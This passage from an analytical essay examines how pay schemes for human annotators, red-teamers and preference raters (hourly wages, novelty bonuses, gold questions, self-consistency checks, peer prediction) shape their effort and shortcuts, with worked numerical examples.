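The 19 annotators were professionals, about ten on each version, and Bowman and colleagues regularly told them to avoid patterns such as writing shorter entailments than contradictions. This advice may have improved even the baseline data, where the average sentence length for each label ranged from 10.2 to 10.6 tokens, versus 11.0 to 12.5 in a comparable sample of MultiNLI. The versions ran one after another with many of the same people, so annotators had received more of this advice by the time they reached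 the later ones. The experiment therefore doesn't show what anonymous workers paid per item would do with an edit box.

Nangia, Sugawara and colleagues (2021) tested feedback in a randomised trial, reported in *What Ingredients Make for an Effective Crowdsourcing Protocol for Difficult NLU Data Collection Tasks?* They assigned crowdworkers to one of four ways of writing multiple-choice questions. One group only wrote questions, and a second also explained them. The other two groups were trained and then worked in rounds, with feedback after each round and a decision about who could continue. Experts judged the work in one of these groups, and other crowdworkers did so in the other.

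Questions became harder for models when experts gave writers feedback and kept the best writers, but not when writers were asked for explanations or trained with feedback from other crowdworkers. Among questions on which human readers all agreed, the gap between human and model scores was on average twice as large with expert feedback and selection as with the plain version of the task. Because the trial combined feedback with selection, part of that gain may come from keeping the best writers rather than from the feedback.

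Experts are expensive, and writers who get regular feedback can learn a particular expert's preferences, which then act as another acceptance rule. Explanations may still be useful in rating tasks. In *STAR*, Weidinger and colleagues required raters to give a reason for each judgment. When two raters differed by at least two points on a four-point scale, a third read both reasons before deciding. The researchers found the reasons thoughtful. Writing a reason takes more effort than clicking, but workers can get one from a chatbot, and the obstacles tested so far reduce chatbot use without ending it.

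### Hourly pay, small teams and bonuses

Weidinger and colleagues paid everyone for their time, at local living-wage rates, "so that there was no incentive to rush". They had no piece-rate group for comparison, so they can't say whether paying by time improved the attacks.

An hourly wage moves the risk of slow work to the requester. At $20 an hour, a red-team conversation costs $2 if the worker completes ten an hour and $4 if the worker completes five. Hourly pay also creates a new shortcut, because workers can record time when they aren't working. Requesters usually respond with time limits and targets, which bring back the pressure that Google's raters complained about.

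Workers on a small, screened team lose more if they are caught taking shortcuts. Suppose a worker earns $17 an hour on a project, could earn $12 elsewhere and expects another 20 hours of work. Dismissal would cost them $100. In the earlier example, the template would then need about a 95 percent chance of acceptance to be worth using, even though it takes a third of the time. A threat of dismissal does little in the last week of a project because workers have few hours left to lose.

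Teams like this bring fewer people's ideas and habits into a dataset. When ten annotators write 8,500 examples, each contributes 850 on average, and a model can learn one person's formula from far fewer examples than that. Screening also takes paid time. Workers can try hard during the trial period and relax afterwards, so the requester has to keep checking.

Bonuses can reward quality, which a piece rate does not. *QuALITY*'s writers earned a bonus only when hurried readers missed a question and careful readers got it right. For red teaming, the equivalent is a bonus for new attacks, but a small one won't be enough. Suppose a requester divides the $8.50 fee for five conversations into $5 for completing them and $0.70 for each one that is new. A worker who reuses an old template collects the $5 in ten minutes, or $30 an hour, while a careful worker still makes $17 an hour. Because the template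 is three times as fast, careful work pays better only if the guaranteed part is less than a third of the total.

That makes at least two-thirds of a careful worker's pay depend on the person or software that decides what is new. Two people can independently have the same idea, but only the first gets the bonus. If software decides by comparing words, a worker can pass by rewording an old attack, which a chatbot can do very quickly. Human judges have to know the earlier attacks. Weidinger and colleagues noted in 2024 that nobody had yet applied rewards for discovering important weaknesses to human red teaming of generative AI. The Gray Swan competition later offered prizes for first breaks, but for a new combination of model and behaviour rather than a new method.

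### Paying raters for passing checks

Ratings are easier to tie to pay because they come in a fixed form. Two 2025 papers with Shang Liu as lead author work out how a company could do this. In one, the company pays raters according to their answers to gold questions. In the other, it shows raters some comparisons twice and pays them for giving the same answer both times.

Like Ho and colleagues' model of proofreaders, both have the rater weigh pay against effort:

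U = G(w) − E(η)

Here η is the level of care, which in the self-consistency model is the share of comparisons that the rater reads properly. E(η) is the effort that care takes, w is the pay, and G(w) is how much the rater values that pay. The papers assume that each further bit of care takes at least as much effort as the last, that raters dislike uncertain pay, and that the company knows enough about raters to predict how they will respond to an offer. In the simplest contract, the rater gets a base payment plus a bonus for passing a check.

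Even careful raters sometimes fail a check by bad luck, and because raters dislike uncertainty, the company has to pay them more overall to accept that risk. If they cared only about their average pay, checking one comparison would be enough in theory. Assuming that raters dislike uncertainty also creates a difficulty with a fixed pass mark. As the company checks more answers, a careful rater becomes almost certain to pass and can ease off until their work is only a little above the mark. Their level of care then depends more on the pass mark than on the number of checks.

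Liu and colleagues propose the repeated comparisons because agreement with experts is a weak test of a rater's care in matters of taste. If people split 60 to 40 on a set of comparisons, a fully careful rater will agree with an equally careful expert 52 percent of the time (0.6² + 0.4²), and someone flipping a coin will agree 50 percent. On three of the four preference datasets they examined, even an ideal test would need roughly 100 to 500 checked comparisons per rater to keep its errors reasonably low.

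A rater's own earlier answer tells the company more. The chance that the two answers match is

1/2 + η(1 − δ)/2

where δ/2 is the chance that a careful rater contradicts themselves. If that happens 5 percent of the time, a fully careful rater matches their earlier choice 95 percent of the time, and a coin-flipper still matches half the time. It takes very few comparisons to tell 95 percent from 50.

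The same paper compares a single bonus with pay that rises steadily with the share of matching answers. With n checked items, the company's loss from being unable to see effort directly shrinks in proportion to 1/√(n log n) under the bonus and 1/n under the steady scheme. Going from 100 checks to 400 would cut the loss by a factor of about 2.3 under the bonus and 4 under the steady scheme. The case for both self-consistency pay and the steady scheme rests on proofs and simulations that use mathematical models of raters, with preferences taken from existing datasets.

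In their paper on gold questions, Liu and colleagues paid 90 Prolific workers to choose the safer of two chatbot responses in nine comparisons, with a bonus worth half the base payment for getting both gold questions right. The researchers had selected gold questions for which a reward model gave one answer a very high probability. For 45 workers, the gold questions looked like all the others. The other 45 saw the same two questions with an added sentence telling them which response to pick.

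| Gold questions | Accuracy elsewhere, workers who passed | Accuracy elsewhere, workers who failed | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden | 92.2% | 81.1% | 11.1 points |
| Openly marked | 90.3% | 83.3% | 7.0 points |

The hidden questions separated good raters from weaker ones somewhat better than the marked questions did. With 45 people in each group and seven other comparisons per person, that difference could be due to chance. The marked questions may also have been a poor version of the method, because at least one told workers to choose the less safe response when the task was to choose the safer one. More importantly, everyone could earn the bonus, so the experiment shows that gold questions can help identify careful raters, but not that the bonus made anybody more careful.

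Gold questions cost money to prepare, and the paper recommends several tens of them, or up to a hundred, because workers can learn to recognise a small set. Choosing them by a reward model's confidence adds another risk. Singhal and colleagues found a bias towards length in their reward model's confident predictions, and if the gold questions share this bias, a rater who always picks the longer response will pass.

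Self-consistency pay shows this weakness even more clearly. It requires one extra rating for each repeated comparison and catches raters who choose at random, the only careless raters its model includes. But a rater who always picks the longer response would match their own earlier answers 100 percent of the time, and so would earn more than the careful rater in the example, who matches 95 percent of the time.

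### Paying for agreement with other raters

A requester who doesn't have the right answers can also compare raters with one another. Paying them simply for agreeing would reward two raters who always answer "yes", because they agree every time. Dasgupta and Ghosh (2013) removed that reward in *Crowdsourced Judgement Elicitation with Endogenous Proficiency* by using a form of peer prediction, which pays workers by a formula that compares their answers with those of other workers.

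Suppose two raters judge whether chatbot replies are harmful. They share one reply, and each also judges a reply that the other doesn't see. The score has two parts:

score = (1 if they agree on the shared reply, otherwise 0) − (1 if their answers to the two different replies match, otherwise 0)

The subtraction removes the agreement that raters would reach without looking at the reply. If half of the replies are harmful and each rater is right 80 percent of the time, they agree on the shared reply with probability 0.8² + 0.2², or 0.68. Their answers to different replies match half the time, so the expected score is 0.68 − 0.50 = 0.18. Two raters who always say "yes" agree on both the shared and the different replies, so they score 1 − 1 = 0, and raters who click at random also average zero.

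Dasgupta and Ghosh proved that, under their assumptions, careful and honest work is an equilibrium, meaning that no rater gains by working differently if the others work honestly. This equilibrium also pays raters more than any other. The proof depends on the assumption that a rater who makes no effort learns nothing about the reply.

However, raters can often learn something about a reply at a glance, such as its length, and base their answers on that. Suppose both raters call every long reply harmful and every short one safe, and half the replies are long. They always agree on the shared reply, and their answers to different replies match half the time. They score 1 − 0.50 = 0.50, nearly three times as much as the two raters who read the replies.

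The next table adds the mixed cases and shows the expected score of the rater named on the left. It assumes that length gives the right answer 60 percent of the time and that readers' mistakes are unrelated to length.

| | The other rater reads | The other rater goes by length |
|---|---|---|
| Reads | 0.18 | 0.06 |
| Goes by length | 0.06 | 0.50 |

A rater earns more by reading the replies when the other raters read them too, as the theorem predicts. But if the others go by length, doing the same pays better, and an honest rater loses money. With these numbers, going by length becomes the better choice once about 21 percent of the other raters do it, even without counting the time it saves. Raters don't have to arrange this in advance, because they can all see which reply is longer.

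In *Incentivizing Evaluation via Limited Access to Ground Truth*, Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown (2016) proved that the problem is general. Whenever raters can coordinate on some signal about the items that takes little effort to observe, peer prediction also allows an equilibrium in which nobody makes the effort to evaluate the items properly. More elaborate formulas of the same type can't eliminate that equilibrium.

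The method also has practical drawbacks. At least two people have to judge some of the same items, and the scores are noisy. Over 50 shared replies, a careful rater's average would typically fall between 0.08 and 0.28, which is hard to explain to someone who relies on the pay for rent. The method leaves very little to reward on matters of taste, since two honest raters would average only 0.02 on comparisons that split careful people 60 to 40. It also doesn't apply to writing new attacks, because requesters want those to differ from one another.

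Gao and colleagues recommend a simpler scheme in which a trusted evaluator judges a small random share of the items. Raters' pay on those items depends on matching the evaluator, and their pay on the rest is fixed. The researchers show that this gives stronger guarantees than a large group of peer-prediction methods and needs fewer trusted judgments.

The bonuses can still be large. Suppose reading a reply properly takes three minutes longer than checking its length, which is worth $0.85 at $17 an hour, and the requester checks one reply in ten. If raters who read are right 80 percent of the time and raters who go by length are right 60 percent of the time, the bonus for a correct answer on a checked reply has to exceed $0.85 / (0.1 × 0.2), or $42.50. A careful rater would then earn an average bonus of $3.40 per reply. If the requester checks only replies on which length gives the wrong answer,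 and readers are still right 80 percent of the time, a bonus of about $10.63 is enough, or an average of $0.85 per reply. But raters who work out how the requester picks the checks can earn the bonus without reading, by calling every long reply safe and every short one harmful.
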